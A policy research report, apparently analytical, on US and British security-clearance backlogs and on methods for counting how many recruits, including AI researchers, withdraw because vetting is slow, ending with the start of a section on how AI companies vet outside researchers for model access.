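DCSA did not say how much each change contributed. The Performance Accountability Council reported that agencies' requests for reinvestigations fell from 7,716 in January–March 2025 to 337 in October–December. But DCSA carried out about 990,000 investigations in fiscal year 2025, excluding quick criminal-history checks, so 7,716 was only around 3 percent of a quarter's work. The backlog figures for these years also probably leave out most reinvestigations. Most of the fall in the backlog must therefore have come from faster work on initial cases, or from fewer of them arriving.

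Fewer new cases could explain much of the drop in the backlog, which shrinks when hiring slows even if investigations get no faster. Some agencies cut staff in 2025, including the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which was hiring again by September 2026. The number of new cases would show whether this explanation is right, but neither DCSA nor the council published it alongside the backlog.

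### Why the backlog rose again in 2026

The backlog rose from 98,000 in January 2026 to over 152,000 in the April–June quarter. The Performance Accountability Council attributed the rise partly to many more requests from the military and other agencies, driven by seasonal hiring, urgent new work and decisions to upgrade some positions to a higher level of vetting. ClearanceJobs reported that DCSA officials told contractors demand for initial investigations had been high since February.

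The other reason was continuous vetting. When an automated check turns up something serious about a person who already has a clearance, an investigator may have to look into it. The number of these cases awaiting resolution tripled in one quarter, from 9,000 to 27,000. Replacing reinvestigations with continuous vetting had saved investigators a great deal of routine work, but these cases offset some of that saving. They may not all be in the 152,000, because the council also says that its total covers only initial cases. If they are, they account for about a third of the rise.

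The larger backlog had not yet raised the published averages, and investigation times kept falling in the same quarter. But the averages lagged behind the backlog in 2018 and may do so again. If DCSA closes cases at its 2025 rate of about 2,700 a day, an extra 54,000 open cases would add 20 days to the average wait. DCSA could avoid this by closing cases faster than it did in 2025, and the next few quarters' averages should show whether it has.

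### Britain's backlog

The United Kingdom has had similar trouble on a smaller scale. In January 2017 it merged two vetting services into United Kingdom Security Vetting. The government had not assessed the merger's likely benefits, costs and risks, and by July 2018 the new service had about 25,600 open cases (Dunton, 2018, *Watchdog sounds alarm on security vetting failings*). The article summarises an investigation by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog.

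A second crisis followed the pandemic. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023), requests for Developed Vetting, the most demanding of the common British checks, rose by 57 percent in 2021–22. The vetting service started that year with 32 percent fewer staff than it estimated it needed, and its old computer system kept breaking down. In April 2022 it finished only 7 percent of Developed Vetting cases within 95 days, against a target of 85 percent.

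The number of open Developed Vetting cases peaked at 14,600 in June 2022. The auditors calculated that this was 9,900 more than the service would hold if it were meeting its targets. The service received an average of about 17,900 requests a year, or 49 a day. If each case took 95 days, the queue formula gives about 4,700 open cases at any time, which is also about 9,900 below the peak.

Britain then took steps similar to those the United States had taken in 2018. From July 2022 the vetting service gave most people whose Developed Vetting was due for renewal another 12 months, and it put new applicants ahead of the renewals already in the queue. By November the backlog had fallen to 11,700. Postponed renewals accounted for 1,200 of the 2,900 cases cleared. Most of the rest probably came from higher output, since the service was completing 49 percent more Developed Vetting cases than a year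 earlier. More candidates were also cancelling because they had found other jobs, which reduced the backlog too.

This cut the average wait for new applicants from 177 days in April to 98 in November, while the average for renewals rose from 190 to 255. For an employer trying to recruit a researcher, this is a good trade-off, because somebody renewing a clearance is normally already at work. But the service and the departments it served both recognised the security risk of letting people keep their access for longer without a fresh check, and Britain had extended renewals before. Britain had also only postponed the work, as the renewals would start to fall due again in July 2023, whereas the United States eventually replaced most of its reinvestigations with automated checks.

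The vetting service had planned to finish modernising its systems by March 2023, but at the time of the audit it expected to finish in 2024–25 at the earliest. In March 2024 a member of Parliament asked the government what was causing the waits for Developed Vetting. The minister's reply, *Vetting* (Glen, 2024), again cited the rise in demand after the lockdowns.

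## Recruits known to have been lost to slow vetting

No public count of AI researchers lost to slow government vetting has surfaced. Officials have warned about such losses since at least 2019, and recruiters at defence laboratories have described how they happen, but these accounts don't include numbers. The most specific recent figure is for roughly 250 people awaiting clearance at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), who had not left. The US National Security Agency and Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, may keep withdrawal figures for their own technical recruits.

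A proper count states how many recruits withdrew, out of how many, and over what period. For example, an agency might report that 40 of the 200 people who accepted its offers in 2025 withdrew within nine months. Surveys, interviews and testimony are weaker evidence but can still be useful. A survey can estimate how common an experience is among the people who answer it. An interview study can explain why people leave, but usually not how many do. Testimony mainly shows that an official thought the problem worth raising, often while asking Congress for more staff or money.

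### Warnings from officials and advisers

In February 2019 Brigadier General Dennis Crall, the Pentagon's deputy principal cyber adviser, told a House subcommittee that IT specialists might lose interest in a defence job if the clearance process delayed them. Defense One's *Security Clearance Delays Are Hurting the Pentagon's Tech Workforce* reported his testimony. His worry was reasonable, since 565,000 investigations were open that month and some clearances took nearly a year. But he was describing a possible loss of IT specialists in general, a much larger group than AI researchers.

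Crall also described a delay caused by a shortage of hiring staff. The department had only five people working on a special programme to hire thousands of IT specialists, and he wanted twice as many. A specialist who lost interest that year may have been waiting for a recruiter to call rather than for an investigation to finish. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Dana Deasy, said US Cyber Command and the Defense Information Systems Agency were well on their way to hiring the people they needed, while the military services had been less successful. Those two organisations also need cleared staff, so slow clearances alone probably don't explain why the services were behind.

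The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body that Congress created, published its final report in 2021. *Technical Talent in Government*, the commission's summary of one chapter, says that slow clearances hindered every other reform of technical hiring. This makes sense for any job that requires a clearance before the first day. If an agency cuts a month from its interviews, the candidate joins the vetting queue a month earlier but still has to wait for a clearance.

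However, the commission thought the biggest obstacle was a belief, often correct, that technologists in government struggle to do meaningful work with modern tools. It cited its staff's discussions with two Pentagon technology groups in May 2019 as support. The summary gives no source for the claim about clearances, which is best treated as the judgement of a well-informed panel.

Senator Mark Warner, who chaired the Senate intelligence committee, raised the same worry at a hearing in July 2024. He said that the time it takes to get a clearance must not put off good people who want to join the intelligence agencies (transcript, Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, *Personnel Vetting, Security Clearance Reform, and Trusted Workforce 2.0*, 2026). His opening statement gave figures for the backlog and the cost of new vetting software, but none for recruits who had gone elsewhere.

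One witness, Radha Plumb, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, testified because her staff had spent 90 days helping to work out how to rescue the government's new vetting software, which was five years late. She recommended rebuilding the way the system handled data, forming better technical teams and updating the software continuously. Her opening statement and her answers to Senator Michael Bennet were about software, so they are not evidence that the Pentagon was losing AI researchers to slow vetting.

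Advocates have used invented examples in place of known cases. *The Pentagon Needs AI Talent*, a 2026 brief from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes a fictional data scientist called Maya who applies to the Pentagon, hears nothing for more than five weeks and takes a job at a company. The delay is in hiring, before vetting begins, so faster background investigations would not have kept her.

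The brief also says that the Pentagon has no comprehensive data on which of its AI staff leave or why. If so, it probably knows even less about applicants who never joined.

### What recruiters told Johns Hopkins researchers

The most detailed account of how delay drives technical people away comes from a study by the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, which Michael Moskowitz and three colleagues finished in December 2022. Congress had ordered the Department of Defense to examine how it could attract technical experts, and the department paid the laboratory to do the work. The department's *Mechanisms for Attracting and Retaining High Quality Talent* (2024) contains the study and the department's reply to Congress.

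The researchers interviewed human resources staff at the department, at some of its laboratories and at their own, as well as other people involved in defence research. Interviewees said the clearance process discouraged even candidates who could probably get a clearance, partly because of the wait. Candidates often could not start work until they had a final clearance, and months without a salary could strain their finances. The prospect was worse for people who expected a longer wait because of foreign travel, foreign relatives or student debt.

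Carla Benning, who spent a year in Switzerland, might turn down a defence job because she had heard how long vetting could take. The agency would have no record of a withdrawal, since she would never have entered vetting.

The researchers also concluded that some organisations could legally hire foreign nationals but that the wait for security processing made hiring them infeasible in practice. Those organisations may have stopped trying. If so, even a perfect count of withdrawals would leave out the foreign researchers they would otherwise have approached.

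These findings come mainly from employers, who may not know why a candidate withdrew. Somebody who turns down a job may blame the wait because it is more polite than criticising the work. The Applied Physics Laboratory also recruits researchers for defence work, so its staff had an interest in faster clearances. The mechanism the interviewees described is plausible, but interviews with candidates who withdrew would be stronger evidence.

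The study's researchers collected 1,668 advertisements for research jobs at federal agencies and research centres. About 230 came from Defense Department research institutions, and of these, 71 percent required some form of clearance and 29 percent required Top Secret or higher. These figures show what share of the jobs could lose a candidate to slow clearances, but not how many did. The proportion varied by field and employer. In a separate sample of jobs in hypersonics, the study of very fast flight, all the government posts required a clearance, compared with 57 percent in industry and 8 percent in universities.

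In its reply to Congress, the Department of Defense accepted that security and clearance barriers sometimes prevented or delayed recruitment. But it saw no need for a new programme to attract technical experts, because it believed its existing programmes and hiring powers were enough. It gave no figure for lost recruits to support this view, so the reply is weak evidence that the losses were small.

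### Why official statistics miss withdrawals

GAO's *DHS Hiring* (2024), an audit of the Department of Homeland Security, reports that members of Congress and contractors were concerned that slow decisions might cause candidates to drop out. It also lists the figures that agencies had to send to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence under rules from 2018. These cover cases started, cases awaiting adjudication, interim clearances, clearances granted, denied or revoked, appeals, and cases with incomplete information.

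The list has no category for candidates who withdrew. Some may be counted among the cases with incomplete information, but the totals alone don't show how many. This may be why the Performance Accountability Council gave no number when it wrote that many qualified candidates had given up on government work.

A vetting office can collect the reasons for cancellations as part of its normal work. Britain's did so in 2022 and found that more candidates were leaving for other jobs. That finding covers Developed Vetting as a whole, not AI researchers in particular.

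GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2025) surveyed 45 federal agencies and a representative sample of 626 contractors about recent vetting reforms. An estimated 45 percent of contractors said that preliminary determinations had become faster, and 52 percent found it at least somewhat challenging to get information about ongoing investigations. The margin of error was up to 13 percentage points. The second result matters for recruitment because a company that can't find out how a case is going has little to tell a candidate who is considering another offer.

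The survey covered speed, efficiency, information quality and risk management. Its percentages are shares of companies, so they cannot be converted into a share of candidates. But Congress has told GAO to repeat the survey every two years through 2029, and the auditors could ask each contractor how many people accepted offers in the past year and how many of them withdrew before a clearance decision. Large contractors probably have the records to answer.

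| Evidence | Grade | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Crall's remarks in 2019, from Defense One | Official's testimony | Slow clearances could make IT specialists lose interest |
| NSCAI, 2021 | Judgement of an expert panel | Slow clearances hold back other hiring reforms |
| Johns Hopkins study, from the Department of Defense | Interview study | Recruiters believe the wait discourages technical candidates |
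| Warner's remarks in 2024, from the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence | Senator's statement | The committee's chairman was worried about lost recruits |
| Plumb's remarks at the same hearing | Official's testimony | Problems with vetting software; nothing about lost recruits |
| GAO, 2025 | Survey of agencies and contractors | Employers' views of vetting speed |
| CISA's figure, from DiMolfetta | Official's count | About 250 people were waiting in September 2026 |

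### The 250 people waiting at CISA

CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, gave the figure of 250 to reporters at a conference on 9 September 2026, and their articles described it differently. DiMolfetta wrote of prospective hires awaiting clearance, which suggests a delay. Smalley (2026), in *CISA head says agency must change quickly*, reported that CISA had already screened and hired these people. Geller (2026), in *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*, described them as new employees about to rebuild the agency's core teams.

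Andersen's count of 250 included only people who were still waiting, not those who had given up before September, so it can't show how many recruits had been lost. Some of the 250 would go on to start work, some might take other jobs, and the government might refuse a few. They were not all technical recruits, as Smalley reported that CISA's hiring priorities included regional field workers and emergency communications staff.

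Ordinary processing times could produce a pool of this size. In June the Secretary of Homeland Security, Markwayne Mullin, had promised to refill about 600 jobs at CISA. High-risk cases were projected to take an average of 146 days government-wide in April to June 2026. If CISA made 600 offers evenly over a year and each recruit waited that long, then by the queue formula 240 would be waiting at any time (600 × 146 ÷ 365). If an agency hired twice as many people, twice as many would be waiting, even if it lost none of them.

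If recruits can instead start after a preliminary determination, which took 24 days on average for high-risk cases, only about 40 people would be waiting at any time. A pool of 250 would then suggest that most recruits were not starting early, or that CISA had made many of its offers at once. Andersen's figure alone is not enough to tell which, but the dates on which the 250 people accepted their offers would help.

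Even a survey of the 250 would distort the typical wait. It would overrepresent people with slow cases, because someone whose case takes 300 days is ten times as likely to be in the pool on any given day as someone whose case takes 30. It would also miss people who had already left because of the delay.

The 250 also account for less than half of CISA's shortage. In November, Newsroom America's *Walkinshaw Presses DHS Secretary on CISA Staffing After Nationwide Outages* (2026) reproduced a message in which Representative James Walkinshaw said buyouts, layoffs and budget cuts had shrunk the agency from nearly 3,400 employees to roughly 2,200. Mullin had said it needed 2,800. If all 250 joined and nobody else left, CISA would be about 350 people short, assuming the 2,200 did not already include them.

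Greig (2026) reported in *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* that Andersen had planned earlier in the year to hire 300 people. If the 250 were part of that group, each of the other 50 might have already started work, not yet been chosen by CISA, or accepted an offer and then withdrawn. Only those who withdrew would be lost recruits, and the published figures do not show how many, if any, did.

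An update in November could have settled some of this, but according to Walkinshaw, Mullin could not tell a congressional hearing how many fully onboarded employees CISA had. Without that number, outsiders could not know how many of the 250 had started.

In fiscal year 2022, CISA took an average of 163 days to hire 214 cyber specialists, against a target of 150 days, according to GAO. CISA counted from around the interview stage to the first day at work. Like the clearance averages, this figure leaves out anyone who gave up during the process.

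### How to count recruits from offer to first day

An agency that wants to know how many people it loses should follow every candidate in a chosen group. In the Office of Personnel Management's standard 14-step hiring process, vetting begins after a candidate accepts a tentative offer. The security check is step 12, and the first day at work is step 14. The acceptance is a good place to start the count because both sides have said yes by then.

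The invented example below shows the end-of-December status of 200 people who accepted offers between January and March. For simplicity, nobody in the example can start work before the final clearance decision.

| Stage | Entered | Refused on security grounds | Withdrew | Employer cancelled the job | Still waiting | Moved on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form and fingerprints | 200 | 0 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 188 |
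| Investigation | 188 | 0 | 24 | 2 | 22 | 140 |
| Adjudication | 140 | 6 | 8 | 0 | 16 | 110 |
| Cleared, awaiting first day | 110 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 100 |
| Whole group | 200 | 6 | 47 | 5 | 42 | 100 |

The bottom row counts each of the 200 people once: 6 refused, 47 withdrawn, 5 cancelled, 42 waiting and 100 at work. Any other total would mean the agency had lost track of someone.

By the end of the year, 47 of the 200 recruits (23.5 percent) had withdrawn. The 100 who had not started also included refusals, cancelled jobs and 42 people still waiting, so vetting had not driven away half the recruits. Excluding the 42 would give a withdrawal rate of 30 percent (47 of 158), but this would wrongly assume that they would withdraw at the same rate as everyone else.

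The final withdrawal rate will be 23.5 percent if none of the 42 withdraws and 44.5 percent if all of them do. The agency can avoid this uncertainty by counting only withdrawals within nine months of acceptance. Everyone in the group accepted by the end of March, so by the end of December the agency had followed each person for at least that long. It can use the same window for next year's group.

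Knowing the stage at which candidates withdrew helps in deciding what to fix. In this example, just over half of the withdrawals happened during the investigation, so that is the first place to look. But five people withdrew after receiving a clearance. Those losses would be especially expensive, and faster investigations might have prevented some of them by giving candidates a decision before another employer made an offer.

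#### Using recent recruits

An agency that does not want to wait nine months for its first result can include people who accepted offers more recently, if it accounts for the shorter time it has followed them.

Suppose it has followed 100 recruits for six months and another 50 for only three. During the first three months, 15 of the 150 withdraw and 45 start work, so 90 are still waiting. Of those 90, 60 belong to the older group, and 12 of these withdraw in the next three months. The calculation has three steps:

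1. In the first three months, 15 ÷ 150 = 10 percent withdraw.
2. After three months, 90 ÷ 150 = 60 percent are still waiting. Among those whom the agency follows further, 12 ÷ 60 = 20 percent withdraw by month six.
3. The estimated share who withdraw within six months is 10 percent + (60 percent × 20 percent) = 22 percent.

Dividing all 27 withdrawals by all 150 recruits gives 18 percent, which is too low because 50 of the recruits have not yet had the chance to withdraw in months four to six. Statisticians call the better estimate a cumulative incidence. It assumes that newer recruits will behave like older ones, which might be wrong if the wait has recently become much longer.

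#### Records the count needs

Each record needs the date of every stage, entered when it happens. GAO found that parts of the Department of Homeland Security started measuring hiring time at different steps, and that staff in one part estimated missing dates by assuming that a step took one day. An average based on estimated dates could hide the stage where most people leave.

Counting lost recruits also requires consistent job titles. Homeland Security staff typed titles into the vetting system by hand, and auditors found that 357 of CISA's information technology specialists had the most common title, while another 408 had variations of it, some differing only in spacing. A search for the most common title alone would have missed more than half of the specialists. An agency that wants to count AI researchers would do better to assign their jobs a code when it makes the offer, since "computer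 scientist" or "data scientist" could cover many kinds of work.

Some waiting is the candidate's own choice. Homeland Security officials told GAO that recruits might put off their first day to finish a degree or a military obligation, sometimes adding 100 days. If Benning accepts an offer in January but doesn't finish her doctorate until June, a five-month check doesn't delay her start. The agency should record the earliest date she could start and count the delay from then. It should still count any withdrawal after she accepts.

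The reason for a withdrawal is harder to record accurately. A candidate may leave because of the wait, the pay or a change in family plans, and may not tell the agency the real reason. Some people probably withdraw because they expect a refusal. If a candidate leaves just after an investigator asks about a hidden debt, vetting may have worked. The agency should therefore record whether anyone had raised a security concern before the candidate left, and report withdrawals that followed such a concern separately.

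The remaining difficulty with AI researchers is that the numbers are small. If an agency makes offers to ten researchers and two withdraw, the observed withdrawal rate is 20 percent, but the usual 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 3 to 56 percent. A single agency might need many years to get a precise estimate. Several agencies could get one sooner by using the same stages and job codes and combining their results.

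## Separating vetting from pay and other causes of loss

Suppose Benning accepts the laboratory's offer in January, waits five months for a clearance, and then takes a job at an AI company that pays twice as much. The laboratory would record a withdrawal during the investigation. A sceptic could argue that she would have taken the better-paid job anyway, so the laboratory lost her because of its salaries.

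Candidates often turn down jobs that involve no vetting. Gartner (2026), a business research company, found that 48 percent of candidates accepted their most recent job offer in the last quarter of 2025, down from 85 percent two years earlier. ClearanceJobs' *2024 Cleared Recruiting Guide* (2024) reported that candidates accepted 60 percent of offers, based on a survey of recruiters who hire people with clearances. Most of those candidates probably had clearances already, so a long background investigation can't explain most of the refusals.

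But both surveys count people who refused an offer, whereas candidates who withdraw during vetting have already accepted one. A better baseline, which neither survey gives, would be the share of people who accept a job that needs no vetting and then back out before their first day.

The sceptic also assumes that the company's offer would have tempted Benning just as much if she had started work in February. By June she would have had colleagues, a salary and a half-finished project. She might still have left, but the laboratory would have had four months of her work. A long wait gives every other cause of loss more time to take effect, so Benning could truthfully say that she left for the money even if a faster clearance would have kept her. It is therefore useful for an employer to estimate how many more recruits would have started if the wait had been shorter.

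### Pay and competing offers

In the 2026 recruiter survey, 43 percent of recruiters named higher pay as the leading reason candidates refused offers, and 34 percent named another offer the candidate already had, according to ClearanceJobs. Two years earlier, the two answers had tied at 28 percent.

These answers come from recruiters rather than candidates. ClearanceJobs' *The 2026 Cleared Recruiting Guide* (2026), which the defence contractor Leidos sponsored, covers recruiting teams across the defence and intelligence community. In 2024 the survey had 301 respondents, of whom 81 percent worked for government contractors and 4 percent for federal agencies. If the 2026 sample was similar, the results reveal little about the government's own hiring.

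The survey also mostly concerns candidates who have already been through vetting. Security Magazine's *Security Clearance Wait Times Frustrate Recruiters, Applicants* (2012) reported an older ClearanceJobs survey in which 17 percent of hiring managers considered only people with active clearances for jobs that required one, and another 56 percent needed most of their recruits to have one. The 43 percent figure therefore doesn't mean that pay causes 43 percent of withdrawals during vetting.

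A candidate may have another offer because of delay, since each extra month gives other employers time to interview them. The other answers that ClearanceJobs published in 2024 were flexible hours, remote work, staying with the current employer, and "other", which only 1 percent chose. None was about waiting for a clearance, so if a candidate got tired of waiting and went elsewhere, the recruiter would probably have chosen "has another offer".

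Complaints about pay can partly reflect income lost while waiting for clearance. Early-career IT workers with clearances earn an average of $82,753, according to ClearanceJobs' *New Report Reveals Security Clearance Compensation Climbs to Record High* (2026). If Benning's salary were the same and she waited 146 days with no income, she would lose about $33,000. Recruiters in the 2026 survey put the average maximum sign-on bonus at $10,158, which would cover less than a third of that loss. Someone who could stay in a paid job while waiting would lose much less.

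Pay still matters after people are cleared. In the same ClearanceJobs salary report, 78 percent of cleared professionals said they were at least somewhat likely to change jobs within a year, and nearly two-thirds named higher pay as the main thing that would make them happier at work. Faster vetting would not help keep these people, because they already have their clearances.

### Losses that faster vetting would not prevent

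Some candidates give up before vetting begins. *The Future of Civilians in National Security*, published by the Washington research organisation CNAS, lists opaque hiring practices and limited access to professional networks alongside long clearance processes as obstacles to government work. Contractors' hiring can be slow too. In a 2026 ClearanceJobs survey, nearly a third of recruiters said that cleared technical jobs took 41 to 60 days to fill, measured up to the candidate's acceptance. A candidate who needed a new clearance would then have to wait for vetting as well.

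Drug rules deter some people regardless of how long vetting takes. Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues (2026), in *Insights and Tools to Improve the Applicant Experience*, cite earlier RAND research that found younger applicants were more likely to have used marijuana, which some states allow but federal law prohibits. They also report that some applicants wrongly believe student debt or foreign travel automatically disqualifies them. Vetting causes these losses, but not through delay, so an agency could process applications faster and still lose people who have used marijuana. Explaining the rules clearly might keep applicants with student debt.

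Others dislike the conditions of classified work, which often requires them to be on site and may prevent them from publishing. When ClearanceJobs asked recruiters in 2024 about clearance-related problems, 23 percent ranked cleared people's unwillingness to work on site first, and 20 percent chose processing times. Someone who objects to working in a secure building will probably refuse the offer or withdraw soon after learning the conditions, so if withdrawals continue steadily into the fifth month, the wait is a more likely cause.

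### What job moves reveal about the Defense Department

*The Race for U.S. Technical Talent* (Gehlhaus, Ryseff and Corrigan, 2023), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, tracked technical workers as they changed jobs. It used data that the company Revelio Labs compiled from LinkedIn profiles. Its industry analysis covered about 12 million US technical positions that began between 1998 and 2021. Most were ordinary software, data and IT jobs, so AI researchers were a small part of the sample.

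More than 75 percent of the moves between the Defense Department and other sectors were outward. The study's counts add up to 75,792 departures and 22,117 arrivals. Of those who left, 1,525 went to the six big technology companies in the study, while 167 people joined the department from those companies.

The people who left the Defense Department had already joined it, so their departures don't show that slow vetting keeps technologists out. Anyone who gave up during vetting never had a department job to list on LinkedIn. Slow clearances could have reduced the number of arrivals, but the data can't show how many more people would have come if clearances had been faster.

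Military careers could also produce much of the imbalance. Gehlhaus and colleagues mention natural career attrition as a possible cause. Someone who joins the military straight from school and later leaves for a software company counts as a departure but not as an arrival from another sector. A department that recruits many people at the start of their careers would therefore show a net outflow even if it cleared every recruit immediately.

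Many jobs at defence contractors require the same clearances as the department's, but contractors' arrivals and departures were nearly balanced, at 182,161 and 175,634. If clearance delays were the main reason for the department's outflow, contractors should have had a similar outflow. The comparison is rough because the study's contractor category includes aviation companies whose staff may not need clearances.

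Delay alone doesn't explain the timing of the decline either. The department's share of new technical positions fell from 3.0 percent in 2002–05 to 2.4 percent in 2010–13, before the backlog began to grow in 2014, and then to 0.9 percent in 2018–21. Slow vetting may have contributed to the later decline, but contractors' share was 4.4 percent in both 2010–13 and 2018–21, despite the record backlog in 2018.

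Gehlhaus and colleagues state that they do not offer a causal explanation of their findings. They suggest that a long clearance process could discourage technologists from entering defence work, and that people with a clearance may be reluctant to take a job that would let it lapse. If so, vetting reduces both arrivals and departures, and the difference between them is a poor measure of its overall effect.

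### What applicants report

Walsh and colleagues recount that applicants in earlier RAND research described being "in the dark" after they submitted their questionnaires. Many heard nothing until an investigator contacted them or the agency made a decision. At an industry meeting in October 2025, one participant described applicants panicking because they had expected a call within 30 days and had heard nothing for three months.

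Walsh and colleagues held four interviews with government vetting experts from two agencies, attended three meetings with industry security officers, and reviewed RAND's previous work. They did not interview applicants. The Performance Accountability Council's programme office paid for the study.

*National Security Employment* reports that infrequent communication leads to frustration, anxiety and attrition, citing Stebbins, Girven and Ryan (2023). Stebbins and colleagues recommended that agencies develop measures of candidates' experience and collect the data in a standard way, which suggests that agencies did not yet have good figures. Infrequent communication plausibly leads to attrition, but neither study gives the number of people who left because of it.

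Silence and delay are easy to confuse because they usually occur together. If Benning hears nothing for five months, she may accept another job because she assumes the government is going to refuse her. A monthly message saying her case is normal might keep her, even if the investigation took just as long. Other complaints in the RAND research would apply even to a quick check. Some applicants described aggressive interviewers, and some dual and naturalised citizens felt investigators had unfairly questioned their loyalty.

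### Whether the best candidates leave first

A head count understates the loss whenever the most capable recruits are the most likely to leave. If an agency loses three of ten recruits, and the three include the only two who could have led a new research project, it may be unable to start the project.

This seems likely because the most capable people usually have the most offers. However, an established researcher may be able to wait in a well-paid job, while a new graduate such as Benning needs a salary soon. Gartner also found that highly skilled employees were more likely than others to stay in their current jobs. Some of the best researchers may therefore never accept a government offer, and so would not be counted among the withdrawals.

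No published study appears to compare candidates who withdrew from security vetting with those who stayed. The best evidence is indirect and comes from schools, which often hire teachers late.

Levin and Quinn (2003), in *Missed Opportunities*, studied four urban US school districts that made most of their job offers in mid-to-late summer, after neighbouring districts had done much of their hiring. In the three districts with data on withdrawals, between 31 and 58 percent of promising candidates withdrew. In the district with the highest rate, the people who withdrew had a higher average university grade than those the district hired (3.21 against 2.96) and were 40 percent more likely to have a degree in the subject they would teach. The two groups had similar amounts of teaching experience.

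The district chose its new teachers from the applicants who remained, so part of the gap in grades may be because it chose poorly. Levin and Quinn also worked for The New Teacher Project, an organisation that helped districts recruit. Their surveys of applicants who withdrew had only 24 to 94 respondents in each district.

Vetting offices could still copy two of the researchers' questions: why people withdrew, and whether they would have accepted an earlier offer. Between 50 and 69 percent of those who withdrew gave late hiring as a reason, while only 2 to 24 percent gave salary. But when the researchers asked people in two districts whether they would have accepted an earlier offer, only about half said they definitely or probably would have. An office that asks only why people left may therefore overestimate how many a faster process would have kept.

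James, Kraft and Papay (2022) had better data on teachers' ability in *Local Supply, Temporal Dynamics, and Unrealized Potential in Teacher Hiring*, which used five school years of hiring records from Boston's public schools. Among applicants who already taught there, those with evaluation scores one standard deviation above average stopped applying after an average of five days, compared with 67 days for those one standard deviation below. Many of the stronger teachers had probably found jobs in other Boston schools, so this is evidence of how fast good candidates find work, not of how many the city lost.

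Schools that advertised early also hired more effective teachers, though the estimates based on pupils' test scores were imprecise. But schools with more applicants did not generally make better hires once James and colleagues accounted for timing. Even if an employer keeps more strong candidates by moving faster, it still has to identify which candidates are strong.

Late hiring may also leave schools with weaker teachers beyond the first year. Papay and Kraft (2016), in *The Productivity Costs of Inefficient Hiring Practices*, found that maths teachers hired after the school year began remained less effective later on, but they did not find the same lasting difference for reading teachers. They interpret the maths result as a sign that better candidates had already taken other jobs.

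These results from teaching are hard to apply to AI research because teachers need a job by September and pay scales limit how far schools can outbid one another. An AI company can make an offer in any month and raise the salary if a candidate hesitates.

### Indirect evidence from visa delays

Scientists who apply for US visas sometimes face a security check called Visas Mantis. GAO found that the average check took about 15 days in November 2004, down from 67 days in its previous report. The earlier report recorded fears that visa delays were losing the United States top students to other countries, but GAO had set out to study how long the checks took and possible remedies, not the number of students lost.

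A researcher with university admissions records could still test the effect of faster checks by comparing the share of admitted foreign students who enrolled before and after the change. Foreign students in subjects that rarely triggered the check would be the comparison group, since they faced the same tuition fees and much the same competition from universities abroad.

*The impact of permanent residency delays for STEM PhDs* (MacGarvie and Kahn, 2020) measured the effect of a different immigration delay. It found that the share of Chinese graduates of US science and engineering doctoral programmes who stayed in the country fell by 2.1 percentage points for each year they had to wait for permanent residency. Among Indian graduates facing delays of at least five and a half years, the share who stayed was 10.6 points lower. An earlier version of the paper found that the growth of science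 in graduates' home countries was also an important influence on whether they stayed.

It would be a mistake to conclude from the Chinese figure that a five-month wait for a security clearance loses fewer than one recruit in a hundred. Graduates waiting for permanent residency can usually work in the United States in the meantime, whereas Benning may have no salary until her clearance arrives.

### Comparisons that would isolate the effect of the wait

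Early starts offer a good test of whether the wait itself drives recruits away, because they remove most of it but leave the salary, drug rules and type of work unchanged. An analyst could compare the withdrawal rates of recruits who start after a preliminary determination with those of recruits who must wait for the final decision. Within one agency this comparison would be biased, since recruits may have to wait because the first checks found a problem, and may then withdraw because they expect a refusal. A fairer test would compare recruits with clean first checks at agencies that allow early starts with similar recruits at agencies that never do, for similar jobs at similar pay.

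Another option is to study one agency before and after its vetting times change. The job market may have changed too, so the study needs a comparison group unaffected by the change in vetting times. Recruits who already have clearances would work well if the agency can accept them quickly. The invented figures below show the calculation.

| Recruits | Withdrew when new clearances took eight months | Withdrew when they took five months | Change |
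|---|---|---|---|
| Need a new clearance | 24% | 16% | −8 points |
| Already cleared | 10% | 7% | −3 points |

Withdrawals fell by 3 points even among people already cleared, perhaps because other employers were hiring less. Subtracting this from the 8-point fall leaves 5 points as the estimated effect of faster clearances. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the job market affected both groups equally, which would be wrong if, for example, contractors had stopped competing for cleared staff but AI companies were still recruiting everyone else.

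Chance differences in workload could also help. Suppose two similar recruits apply a few months apart, and the second waits much longer because several investigators have just left. An analyst could compare many such pairs from the same region. Comparing recruits from different regions would be less reliable, because a vetting office near San Francisco might be both slow and surrounded by AI companies making offers.

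The most convincing evidence would come from a lottery. If an agency had 100 equally urgent cases but could speed up only 50, it could choose the 50 at random and then compare how many recruits withdrew from each group. It could also test the effect of communication by sending monthly updates to a random half of its recruits without changing how fast it handled their cases.

A lottery would need about 400 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in withdrawals from 24 to 16 percent. Agencies would probably have to pool their AI recruits or include other technical staff.

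A survey experiment could reach AI researchers more easily. It would ask doctoral students to choose between pairs of imaginary jobs with different salaries, start dates, drug rules and freedom to publish. Their choices would show how much extra pay they would want for each month of waiting. The survey could also reach people who would never apply, although students may choose differently when a company offers them a real job.

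## How outside researchers are vetted for AI model access today

An outside researcher who needs more than an AI company's public product offers has to ask the company for access. By late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both ran public application schemes. Most give approved users a model that refuses fewer requests in cybersecurity or biology. The companies mention no access to weights or internal activity in their descriptions, so the schemes offer black-box access with fewer safeguards.

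The checks are far lighter than a federal background investigation. They mostly cover who the applicant is, where they work and what they want to do. Anthropic aims to decide the simplest cases in two days.

### Anthropic's Mythos models

Anthropic sells the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2, which is on general sale with safeguards that block or limit its performance in risky areas, and as Claude Mythos 5.2, which is for vetted users. Anthropic says in *Claude Mythos 5.2* that it restricts models this capable because people could misuse them to create cyberattacks or dangerous weapons. Biologists apply through a Life Sciences Verification Program, and security teams through a Cyber Verification Program.

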